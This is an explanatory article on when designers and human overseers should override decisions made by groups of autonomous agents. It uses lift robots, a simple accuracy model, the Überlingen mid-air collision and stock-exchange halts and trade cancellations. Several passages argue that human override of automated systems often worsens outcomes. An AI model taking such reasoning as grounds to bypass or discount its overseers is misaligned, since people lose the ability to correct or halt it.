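# Designer override of decisions made by groups of autonomous agents

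## What a designer override is, and why it conflicts with deciding among the agents

A designer override lets the people who built a group of autonomous machines stop, undo or replace what the machines decide together. Suppose several delivery robots in an office building are waiting for one lift. Each broadcasts how urgent its load is and how far it has to go. They all apply the same ranking rule to this information, and the top-ranked robot rides first. Nobody in the building takes part in the decision. But the manufacturer has kept a channel into the robots that lets an engineer cancel the result and send a different robot up.

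Each robot is an autonomous agent, a machine or program that senses its situation and chooses its actions without step-by-step instruction from a person. The ranking is a group decision, an outcome that several agents determine together, whether by vote, negotiation, agreed protocol or the combined effect of their separate actions. The manufacturer is the designer, which builds the system and sets its rules. The company that runs the building is the operator, and the tenants waiting for their parcels are the people affected. An override is any act from outside the group that stops, reverses or replaces its decision. A caretaker who cuts the power to the lift also overrides the robots, but the designer can build in a means of override before anyone buys the machines and then use it in every building at once.

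How easily an override takes effect depends on how the group is organised. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes centralised systems, where one node decides and informs the others, from hierarchical ones, where agents must comply with those above them, and distributed ones, where all agents are peers with equal weight. If a central scheduler assigns the lift, the engineer sends one command to one machine. In a hierarchy, the command goes to the robot at the top. In a group of peers, the command has to reach every robot, and any robot that misses it carries on with the old result. Frasheri and colleagues count hierarchies as decentralised. A stricter sense is more useful for questions of override, in which decentralised decision-making means that the agents decide among themselves and no single agent or person settles the outcome.

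Who owns the agents also affects how far an override reaches. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, points out that an organisation that governs every agent can reach the whole system, but loses that reach once other organisations' agents join. If a courier firm brings its own robots into the building, the manufacturer can pull its machines out of the queue but cannot move the courier's.

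### Four forms of override, and what each asks of a human

A halt stops the agents without replacing their decision. The engineer needs to know, before the harm happens, that something is going wrong, but doesn't need to know which robot should have gone first. A halt can also work with no human present, through a pre-set rule, meaning a limit or trigger that acts without anyone judging the particular case. University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) describes such an "automated off switch" and gives the example of stock markets that suspend trading in a share when its value leaves a defined range. People then need evidence before deployment that the switch detects trouble and acts fast enough. Stopping isn't always safe, however. A robot that freezes in the lift door blocks everyone, a driverless car needs tens of seconds to get to the side of the road, and a ship may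 need days to reach port. Such systems have to keep working until they reach what safety engineers call a minimum risk state.

A reversal undoes a decision after it has taken effect. The human can step in late, as long as the effects are not yet permanent, but needs a record of what the group decided, what has happened since and who has already relied on the decision. For example, an engineer can call a robot back from the ninth floor, but cannot undo a delivery once the tenant has opened the parcel.

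Case-by-case review is the most demanding form of override because a human must approve or check each decision before it takes effect. For each one, the reviewer must know roughly what the agents knew, in time to act on it, and have an independent standard for judging the decision. The University of York says this knowledge should come from training or from sources outside the system. A reviewer who knows only what the system displays will tend to click "OK", which makes the control illusory. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) proposes a looser arrangement, in which software recommends how to divide work between agents and human experts, and an expert can at any moment refuse a task, take one from an agent or reassign it to someone else. Work does not wait for approval, but an expert who is not watching will not know when to take over a task.

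The designer can also leave today's decision alone and change the rules for future ones, for example by ranking medicines ahead of stationery. This is an override only in the sense that it replaces decisions the group would otherwise have reached. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call it systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, which halts or alters single outputs. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data from days or weeks, such as a tally of late deliveries by type of parcel, so no engineer has to look at any particular ride. But any bad decisions made before the pattern appears in the data still stand.

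### Why designers leave humans out

The most obvious reason is speed, since robots can settle a queue in a fraction of a second and a person needs longer than that to read the screen. Reid and colleagues warn that failures among agents can spread faster than anyone can intervene, and that review procedures built for human-paced work become backlogged. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes the related economic argument that continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency that justified the automation, so people should step in only when set conditions are met.

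Communication links may also be weak or missing. Lift shafts and basements block radio, and robots that can communicate with each other may still have no connection to the manufacturer. In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (2020), a study of people who guide robot collectives, the operator can communicate only with the hub where each collective makes its decision, because the interface's designers did not want to assume that a message could reach every robot.

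Privacy is another concern. A robot's claim to urgency can reveal that someone on the fourth floor takes a particular medicine, which the robots need to know for the ranking but the manufacturer does not. Frasheri and colleagues define privacy among agents as preventing leaks of the personal information that agents hold about the people they act for. Citing earlier work on accountable systems, they also report that participants give up some privacy and anonymity when a system keeps the records needed to hold them to account.

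Finally, the participants may want an outcome that no outsider can influence. The courier firm may accept the ranking rule because the manufacturer cannot change it for a favoured customer. Keeping information from outsiders helps, as a secret ballot does, because someone who cannot see the bids does not know which one to alter, reward or punish.

The forms of override collide with these reasons to very different degrees.

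| | Speed | Weak links | Privacy | No outside sway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Slight if a pre-set rule triggers it, serious if a human must | Serious, unless each agent carries the trigger | Slight: an alarm need not reveal content | Partial: an outsider can block a result but not choose one |
| Reversal | Slight at first, since the group acts before anyone looks | Moderate: records can arrive late, but the undo command must get through in time | Serious: somebody reads the record | Serious |
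| Case-by-case review | Serious: every decision waits | Serious: a dead link stalls the group | Serious | Serious |
| Change of rules | Slight | Slight: an update can wait for a connection | Moderate: totals may be enough | Moderate if the participants can see the change, serious if they cannot |

Case-by-case review is the only form of override that conflicts seriously with all four reasons, and it is what people usually mean when they ask for a human in the loop. A designer who cares only about privacy can keep the power to halt a decision with little loss of privacy. But any override compromises a promise that nobody can sway the result, because even the power to halt lets an outsider veto outcomes until an acceptable one turns up. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and point to guardrails that designers set before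 deployment.

### The arguments on each side

One argument for override is that identical robots with the same software make the same mistake together. Reid and colleagues note that a workforce of independently minded employees has no equivalent of one flaw copied across a whole population of agents. Override also allows for unforeseen situations. No ranking rule anticipates the tenant who has collapsed in the lift, and *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* defends the experts' power to overrule as vital for handling the unexpected. A third argument is accountability. When an outcome emerges from negotiation among several agents, it is hard to say whose decision it was, but a designer who could have stopped it can at least be questioned. However, the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes and should not serve to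 deflect accountability for what the system decides.

The first argument against override is that the overrider often knows less than the agents do. The engineer is reading a summary on a screen two hundred miles away, while the robots are at the lift. Override can also cause harmful delays, as happened with Electric Elves, a team of software agents that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months to move meetings, order lunch and find speakers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user. The agent waited indefinitely, and so did colleagues who had already gone to the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer before the agent acted alone, and under this rule one agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.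 They eventually defined the value of a decision at time t as its expected quality minus the harm that waiting until t does to the team, so a person who would decide better may still be the wrong one to ask. The humans in Electric Elves were users and not designers, but waiting for an engineer's approval would hold up a lift in the same way.

An override channel is also a single point of failure. Whoever steals the manufacturer's credentials controls every robot it has sold, and a dishonest designer already has that control. Gaube and colleagues list attacks on the oversight system among the risks of having one. Participants who know that the channel exists may also stop relying on the group's decisions. For example, a courier firm that suspects the manufacturer of reordering the queue has reason to overstate its own urgency or take its robots elsewhere.

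### When an override improves decisions

Some of this dispute comes down to three numbers. Suppose that every decision is simply right or wrong. The group is right with probability a. The overrider turns a share r of the wrong decisions into right ones and spoils a share c of the right ones. After the override, the proportion of right decisions is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a gives a change of (1 − a)r − ac. The override helps only if this is positive, which means a must be below r/(r + c). A better group leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so an overrider that helps a poor group can harm a good one.

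In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same equation for language models that revise their own answers. Over repeated rounds, accuracy converges on r/(r + c) wherever it starts. The predicted curves closely fitted five rounds of revision across eight models and eight sets of test questions. For an override, repeatedly sending a decision back to the same reviewer would pull a good group's accuracy down to the reviewer's own level. This holds only if the reviewer treats each round as new, as the models in the experiments did, and a person who remembers earlier rulings will not quite do so.

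Researchers disagree about the values of r and c for real people. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reviews evidence that people both miss wrong outputs (low r) and overrule accurate ones (high c). *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that, on most of the evidence, the power to override does not improve outcomes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found better results among call workers who screened cases with the help of a risk score, during a period when the score on their screens was sometimes wrong. Their decisions followed the correct score, which they could not see, more closely than the faulty one, even though many of these overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Presumably they had other information about the case. All of this evidence concerns people who check the output of a single system, so it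 applies to groups of agents only by analogy. The reviewer can also be software. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on language models as overseers, explains its measures with the example of a reviewer that rejects 99% of wrong recommendations and 58% of correct ones. With those figures as r and c, an override would help only a group that is right less than 63% of the time.

The remaining number, a, can be surprisingly high because of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the theorem. It concerns a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and it assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises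 as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group settles near each voter's probability of being right, which is more than half.

If each robot is right 80% of the time about whether the lift is empty, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three robots, 94.2% with five, and 98.0% with nine, because nine robots get it wrong only when at least five err at once. An engineer with override power might correct 70% of the wrong decisions (r = 0.7) and spoil 5% of the right ones (c = 0.05). Out of 1,000 votes, the nine robots get about 20 wrong, and the engineer corrects 14 of those but spoils 49 of the 980 they got right. Accuracy falls from 98% to about 94.5%. The break-even point for this engineer is a group accuracy of 0.7/0.75, or 93.3%, so the override improves the decisions of three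 robots but slightly worsens those of five.

The independence condition matters most here, and it rarely holds in practice. As Dietrich and Spiekermann stress, voters who never influence one another still err together when they share evidence, methods or circumstances. Suppose that in 15% of cases glare from a mirror in the lift affects every camera and makes all the robots wrong, and that otherwise each robot is independently right about 94% of the time. Any one robot is still right 80% of the time, but the majority of nine is now right only 85% of the time, and ninety robots would do no better. Out of 1,000 votes, the same engineer corrects 105 wrong decisions and spoils about 43 right ones, which raises accuracy from 85% to about 91%.

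That gain depends on the engineer seeing something the robots do not. If the engineer judges by the same camera pictures, the glare fools the engineer too. If r drops to 0.2, the override lowers accuracy again, from 85% to about 84%. This is why the University of York's demand for knowledge from outside the system matters in practice.

The inequality also gives every mistake equal weight, which designers seldom want. Driving into a lift with a person in it is much worse than waiting for the next one. At 98% accuracy the engineer spoils about 3.6 decisions for each one corrected, so the override is still worthwhile if an average correction does four times as much good as an average spoiled decision does harm.

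Designers can also restrict the override to doubtful cases. With nine independent robots, a vote of five to four is right only 80% of the time, and about 8% of votes are that close. If the engineer steps in only on these votes, and is at least as accurate on them as on the rest, accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.9%, whereas stepping in every time lowered it. But this restriction doesn't help when the glare makes all the cameras fail together, because the robots then vote nine to nothing for the wrong answer and the engineer doesn't step in.

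## Aircraft that agree on an escape manoeuvre without the controller

Airliners carry a device called TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) for when air traffic control has failed to keep two of them apart. The devices in the two aircraft agree which one will climb and which will descend, and each orders its own pilots to act accordingly. This is about the smallest possible group decision, with two agents and two possible answers. Airlines have used the system since 1990, and that experience has shown what can happen when somebody outside the pair gives a different order.

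### How two units settle on opposite directions

TCAS II needs no ground equipment. Every second, it sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer air traffic radar, and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and height. The system bases its alerts on time rather than distance, according to a guide by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing. For two jets 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots, the result is 36 seconds.

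According to the German accident investigator BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), a collision-avoidance unit at cruising height issues a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that the pilots start looking for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order such as "climb, climb".

Before choosing a direction, each unit checks whether it has received a message from the other. If it hasn't, it chooses based on the geometry of the encounter and then transmits a restriction. A unit that has chosen to climb restricts the other to descending. The other unit usually detects the threat a moment later, finds the restriction and selects a descent. Both repeat their messages once a second while the advisory lasts. Occasionally, they detect each other at the same instant and choose the same direction. The unit with the higher transponder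 address then switches. This rule can be arbitrary because it hardly matters which aircraft climbs, provided the other descends.

The pilots fly the manoeuvre. The designers assume that a crew reacts within five seconds and reaches a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, so both aircraft should be moving apart with about 30 seconds to spare.

None of this passes through the controller on the ground. Current units broadcast the advisory to ground receivers when it appears and every eight seconds after that, but controllers normally learn of it only when a pilot finds time to report it by radio. The designers, as distinct from the controller, are the regulators, standards bodies and manufacturers that specified the system, together with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes the rules for using it. They cannot intervene in a particular encounter.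 They could decide in advance whether pilots should follow the device or the controller when the instructions conflict, but by 2002 they had not settled this clearly.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

That night a cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots was flying north over southern Germany at 36,000 feet, and a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying west at the same height. The air traffic centre in Zurich was responsible for both. One controller was running its whole airspace from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode without the visual conflict warning. They had also disconnected the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger two minutes ahead tried to call Zurich eleven times without getting through.

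The Zurich controller was busy with a late arrival at another airport. The BFU calculated that he had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend and keep the required distance between the aircraft. He gave the instruction a minute after that time.

| Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both units issue a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly, a message that takes almost eight seconds |
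| 36 | The units order the Boeing down and the Tupolev up; in the same second the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain begins to descend |
| 33 | An extra pilot in the Tupolev points out the order to climb; the instructor in command answers, "He is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then places the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 22 | The Boeing's unit orders a steeper descent |
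| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio; the controller, answering a third aircraft, does not take it in |
| 8 | The Tupolev's unit orders a steeper climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if the units had not reacted. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the units' first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The investigators also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed their unit if the controller had not spoken first. On that assumption, the aircraft would not have collided if he had never noticed the conflict.

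This is strong evidence that an uninformed override can be worse than none. The controller had recognised a real danger and chosen a workable remedy, but he didn't know that the Boeing also had an order to descend, and he gave his order to only one of the two aircraft. Once two aircraft have agreed to move in opposite directions, reversing one will usually spoil the manoeuvre. In the terms of the lift example, c is close to 1.

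The controller began to speak before the units had decided anything. His instruction became an override only when the Tupolev's crew preferred it to the units' advisory, and when he repeated it seven seconds after the advisory, which confirmed the crew in their choice. The units and the controller both chose sensibly, but for unrelated reasons, and nothing in the system made their choices agree. The Boeing was perhaps 50 feet lower, so the units sent it down to avoid crossing paths. The controller may have picked the Tupolev because its flight plan already called for a descent to 35,000 feet further along the route.

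The crew got little help from the rules. ICAO's procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority", and its clearest warning against flying opposite to an advisory was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide described the device as a backup to air traffic control but also said that pilots must follow its advisories. The Tupolev's flight manual called visual lookout and the controller's instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision, although the operator's rules prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. ICAO did tell controllers not to interfere once a pilot reported an advisory by radio, but the Boeing's crew did not report theirs until 23 seconds after it was issued.

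The BFU counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident, alongside the staffing in Zurich. A second controller might well have separated the aircraft before either device gave an alert. So the override also came too late at Überlingen, and the accident is not evidence that controllers are worse than the device at keeping aircraft apart in ordinary traffic.

### A rule, a better algorithm and an automatic pilot

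Three months after the accident, the investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller tells them. That is now the established rule. The Swiss regulator, FOCA, obliges pilots to comply at once, even against an air traffic instruction (*Resolution advisories*, 2025). The FAA's guidance also puts the advisory ahead of the controller's instruction, but allows exceptions where compliance would endanger the flight or where the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. A controller who knows about an advisory must not contradict it, and is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others until the manoeuvre is over.

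The designers also changed what happens when a crew disobeys the system's advice. Version 7.0, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried, could reverse its advice during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers had wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots stop trusting the device. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending almost side by side and never met the condition. Engineers had developed a correction before the accident, and in EUROCONTROL's simulation it reversed the advice in time to save both aircraft, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed.

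Version 7.1, whose standards date from 2008, detects this kind of vertical chase. The FAA traces the change to Überlingen and to a near-collision over Japan in 2001, in which pilots also manoeuvred opposite to an advisory. When one crew does this, the new logic reverses the advisory to the crew that is still complying. The units can make only one such reversal in a coordinated encounter.

ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II, replaces many of the hand-written rules for choosing an advisory with tables that engineers compute in advance from models of encounters. It still coordinates with other aircraft, including those with TCAS II. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance*, guidance from the airlines' association IATA, already covers the airliner version, ACAS Xa.

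A rule that the device prevails works only to the extent that pilots obey it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, measured compliance for EUROCONTROL from radar recordings of core European airspace. Drozdowski and Michalski summarise the results, from nine million flight hours, in *What's Going On Up There?*. Pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly. In another 58% of cases they responded too weakly, not at all or in the opposite direction. Opposite responses alone made up 34%, according to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots. Twelve seconds after the advisory, compliance was much better, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

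FlightGlobal reports that pilots' compliance with direct orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the orders lasted, and that about half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed. Low compliance does not necessarily mean danger, because a crew that climbs too gently is still moving in the right direction. EUROCONTROL concedes that the study is not well suited to showing whether safety suffered.

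Pilots themselves report much better compliance. *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of advisories and responding in the opposite direction to 6%. Part of the gap must come from how compliance was measured, because a pilot who climbed too slowly will probably remember having complied. The main reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft. The Tupolev's commander had also seen the Boeing, but the investigators found that darkness and the closing speed ruled out avoiding it by eye.

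A crew may start to follow its advisory and then switch to the controller's instructions. According to a copy of Swiss investigators' findings that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew did this near Bern in June 2011, nine years after Überlingen, and the two aircraft passed within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

Airlines can also withdraw an aircraft from this coordination. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports an average of 50 aircraft a day flying in a mode that warns of traffic but does not advise manoeuvres.

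One remedy is to have the autopilot fly the response instead of the pilots. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the advisory through the autopilot, and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. According to a 50SkyShades press report, *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist*, the A380 and A350 begin the climb or descent without any action by the pilot, partly because Airbus feared that crews would react slowly or wrongly. This prevents the failure seen at Überlingen if the crew lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. It also makes it more important that the units decide correctly, since a crew that has spotted a real error has to notice what the autopilot is doing and take over within seconds.

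### Whether the controller should see the advisory

The investigators also recommended that ICAO develop an automatic link to send advisories to air traffic control, an idea known as RA downlink. The argument for it is that the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their advisory. If the controller had known at once that the Tupolev had an advisory to climb, he might not have repeated his instruction to descend. He could also have warned any other traffic in the way.

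Receiving advisory messages from aircraft is no longer the main obstacle. EUROCONTROL's slides, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), state that messages from the aircraft confirmed every advisory in a year of data, although an advisory whose message never arrived would presumably be missing from the count. But analysts examined these recordings afterwards. Only trials with controllers at live or simulated screens can show whether they stay silent when an advisory appears or feel compelled to intervene.

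The timings at Überlingen also suggest that displaying the advisories to the controller would have been of limited help. He had almost finished his first instruction when they came, too late for any display to prevent it. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so an advisory sent through it could have appeared after he had repeated the instruction. Nobody in the control room noticed the conflict alarm that a computer in Zurich sounded 32 seconds before the collision. BFU doubted that he could have found an instruction certain to save the aircraft, even if he had seen that both were descending.

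The compliance figures raise a further objection, because a downlinked advisory shows what the unit ordered, which is often not what the aircraft is doing. If a third of crews at first move the opposite way, a controller who trusts the display will have a false picture of a third of encounters. A controller who compares the display with the radar will see a crew disobeying and want to correct it by radio in the last half-minute. That brings the controller back into a decision from which the rule had removed them. Lawyers would also have to decide whether the controller's responsibility ends when the message appears or when the aircraft leaves its assigned height.

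On balance, the case for a display is good if its only purpose is to keep the controller from giving instructions. For that, the controller needs to know only that the units have issued advisories, and even a delayed signal could prevent a second contradictory instruction. The case for using the link to help controllers intervene is much weaker, because giving a useful order requires knowing both aircraft's advisories, what each crew is doing and how much time is left.

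No worldwide rule appears to require such a display as of 2025–2026, and some of the most visible uses of advisory data are statistical. CANSO (2025), the association of air traffic service providers, gives its members monthly global figures up to December 2025. IATA planned to expand its data service for airlines in 2025 with measures of how pilots respond to advisories, so that airlines could improve training. Both uses help the industry correct crews' habits over months, but neither gives the controller information during an encounter.

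### What carries over to larger groups

The rule of doing the opposite of the other aircraft works for two aircraft but not for three. If three aircraft are at the same height and can only climb or descend, at least two must move in the same direction. The FAA explains that a unit facing several threats looks for a single compromise, which may be to neither climb nor descend, and that this may leave less than the intended separation from some of them.

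Partial overrides can also be dangerous in other groups of agents, depending on how the members' actions fit together. If an engineer changes one vote out of nine, the majority usually stands. At Überlingen, each aircraft's manoeuvre was right only in combination with the other's, so an order to one aircraft defeated both manoeuvres. In a larger group with the same interdependence, an order to some members can break the plan in more ways. Whoever overrides such a group needs to reach every member, or at least know what the members they can't reach are about to do.

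The decision to put the device above the controller is harder to generalise from. The BFU argued that a pilot has no better basis for choosing a manoeuvre than the device can offer, which is plausible for this task. The units serve one aim that everybody on board shares, and they measure directly most of what they need. Designers also tested the logic in millions of simulated encounters. The FAA's safety studies estimated that there are less than a tenth as many near-collisions with the system as without it, although the system causes a few of its own. A group that has to weigh several aims, or whose members gain by misreporting, would need its own evidence before its designer could justify the same priority. The device's priority also lasts only until the unit announces "clear of conflict", usually within a minute, when the pilots go back to following the controller.

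## Stock exchanges that halt trading programs or cancel their trades

The trading programs on a stock exchange belong to rival firms and, unlike two collision-avoidance units, do not share an aim. Each tries to make money for its owner, often at another's expense. Yet together their trades set the price of every share, and no program or person chooses that price.

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the prices at which programs and people have offered to buy or sell. Suppose the best buying offer is $49.99 and the best selling offer is $50.01. When somebody sends an order to sell at once, the exchange's computer matches it with the offer at $49.99, which becomes the latest price. Once sellers have used up the offers at $49.99, the next sale takes place at the next price down. Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms whose programs buy and sell all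 day to earn perhaps a cent a share and avoid holding many shares. Other programs compare prices across markets and trade on the differences. All these programs react to prices that the others have just produced, so a fall in price can cause further falls even if no program has a fault.

The exchange writes the matching rules and runs the market, so it is both designer and operator. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. The exchange doesn't control the trading firms' programs, but it can halt trading by temporarily refusing to match orders. It can also cancel a completed trade, returning the buyer's money and the seller's shares. Exchanges cancel trades as "clearly erroneous" when the price is too far from a reference price, usually that of the last sale before the trouble. But an exchange cannot see what the buyer and seller have since done in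 reliance on the trade.

### 6 May 2010

The fullest official account of that afternoon is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and securities. Share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

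High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions very briefly, bought many of these contracts and then began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. They had traded in much the same way on the three previous days. The collapse came from the combination of programs that were each operating normally.

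At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where these futures trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. A pre-set rule requires this pause when the next trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level) and push the price beyond a fixed range. Prices rebounded after the pause. Noll (2010), testifying to the Senate for the Nasdaq exchange, noted that Chicago handled nearly all trading in these futures, so its pause was effectively a market-wide halt. The timing suggests that the pause caused the rebound, though one rebound doesn't prove it. Five seconds is long enough for programs to reset, even though it is too short for a person to work out what is happening.

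Trading in individual shares had no such common halt. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were moving sharply, while other exchanges kept trading them. The override therefore reached only part of the group, much as the controller at Überlingen gave an order to only one of two aircraft. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, reports that some people thought the slowdown had deepened the fall by sending orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to arrive.

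As buyers withdrew, sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", bids as low as a penny that market makers had posted only because they were required to quote a price. Shares in some sound companies sold for a cent. The law firm Kelley Drye's client note *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, and the rest fell further.

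The exchanges conferred after the close and decided to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price more than 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. Nasdaq (2010) announced the decision the same day. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Roughly 70% of those securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. InvestmentNews' *No tech or system failures associated with yesterday's decline* reported that Nasdaq said nobody could appeal. The finance blog Calculated Risk (2010) had repeated the 60% figure by 6:53 p.m. in *NASDAQ to Cancel Certain Trades*.

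Nobody had known the figure in advance. For an event of this size, the existing rules let exchanges cancel trades that were at least 10% away from the reference price, but also let them choose a higher threshold after the fact. Under the threshold they chose, somebody who had sold a $40 share for $17 bore the loss, while somebody who had sold it for $15 got the share back. BATS, another exchange, later explained that the announcement had taken so long because the exchanges were deciding on the percentage. Its explanation appears in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), the SEC order that changed the rules that September.

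### Why an unpredictable override drives traders away

During the crash, many firms' systems automatically stopped trading, and their staff had to decide whether to resume. Firms that stayed out told CFTC and SEC staff that they had reached their own loss limits or suspected that the price data were wrong. They also feared that exchanges would cancel some of their trades and leave them with only half of a balanced position.

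This last fear comes from hedging. Suppose a market maker buys a falling share and, to protect itself, sells a fund that contains the share. If the exchange cancels the purchase, the sale of the fund still stands, so the firm is now betting on a further fall in a market that may be recovering.

Let g be the firm's gain if the purchase stands, h its loss on the hedge if the exchange cancels the purchase, and q the probability of cancellation. The expected profit is

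(1 − q)g − qh

which is positive only if q is below g/(g + h). A market maker that expects to gain one cent a share and risks losing 50 cents should stop trading once the chance of cancellation passes about 2%. A speculator who sees a $40 share at half price stands to gain $20 and can accept a chance of nearly 98%. So the threat of cancellation first drives out the firms with thin margins, whose offers normally keep a fall from going far.

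This is the argument for committing to a threshold in advance. An exchange that waits until it has seen the trades can choose the threshold that seems fairest for that day, but traders anticipate this, and on the next bad day some of them leave before there is anything to cancel. If the exchange binds itself to a published threshold, q drops to zero for any trade inside it, and market makers can keep trading there. The exchange loses some ability to repair damage afterward, but it has less to repair because fewer traders leave.

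The interviews are evidence for the direction of this effect but not for its size. Firms explained their decisions after the event, they had an interest in blaming the exchanges, and most had other reasons to withdraw. Nobody has shown how many would have stayed under a clear rule.

When the SEC consulted on new rules, the high-frequency trading firm GETCO and three other firms argued that exchanges should let bad trades stand and correct only their price, so that no trader lost one side of a hedge. The asset manager Wellington objected to routine cancellation and wanted exchanges to prevent such trades. The SEC left both ideas for later and approved fixed thresholds.

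| Situation | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Trades that leak through around an automatic pause in one share | 10% for shares up to $25, 5% up to $50, 3% above that |
| 5 to 19 securities affected within five minutes | 10% |
| 20 or more securities affected within five minutes | 30% |
| Fewer than five securities, no pause | 10%, 5% or 3% by price, with discretion to weigh other factors |

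Nasdaq applied the second of these thresholds in December 2012, when nine stocks traded at abnormal prices in the minute before the opening. Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012) reports that Hewlett-Packard fell 79% to $3.06. Nasdaq cancelled the trades that were more than 10% away from the previous day's close, as anyone who had read the rule could have predicted.

Traders could also exploit fixed thresholds. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, warned that a trader could distort the price of one more security to move an event into the largest category. The threshold would then rise from 10% to 30%, and trades that the exchanges would have cancelled would stand. The SEC answered only that it would pursue illegal manipulation and monitor how the thresholds worked.

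### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a new type of customer order triggered an old defect in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. In 45 minutes it sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded 397 million shares, as Courthouse News reported from the SEC's findings. Knight lost more than $460 million. The loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

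The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, although early reports, as Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* recalls, had suggested that exchanges would cancel a large share of the trades. More than 20 securities were involved, so the 30% threshold applied, and Knight had bought and sold most of the shares at prices much closer to normal than that. Knight also could not rely on its software malfunction, because the 2010 rules had limited the allowance for malfunctions to the exchanges' own systems and deleted a phrase about "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances".

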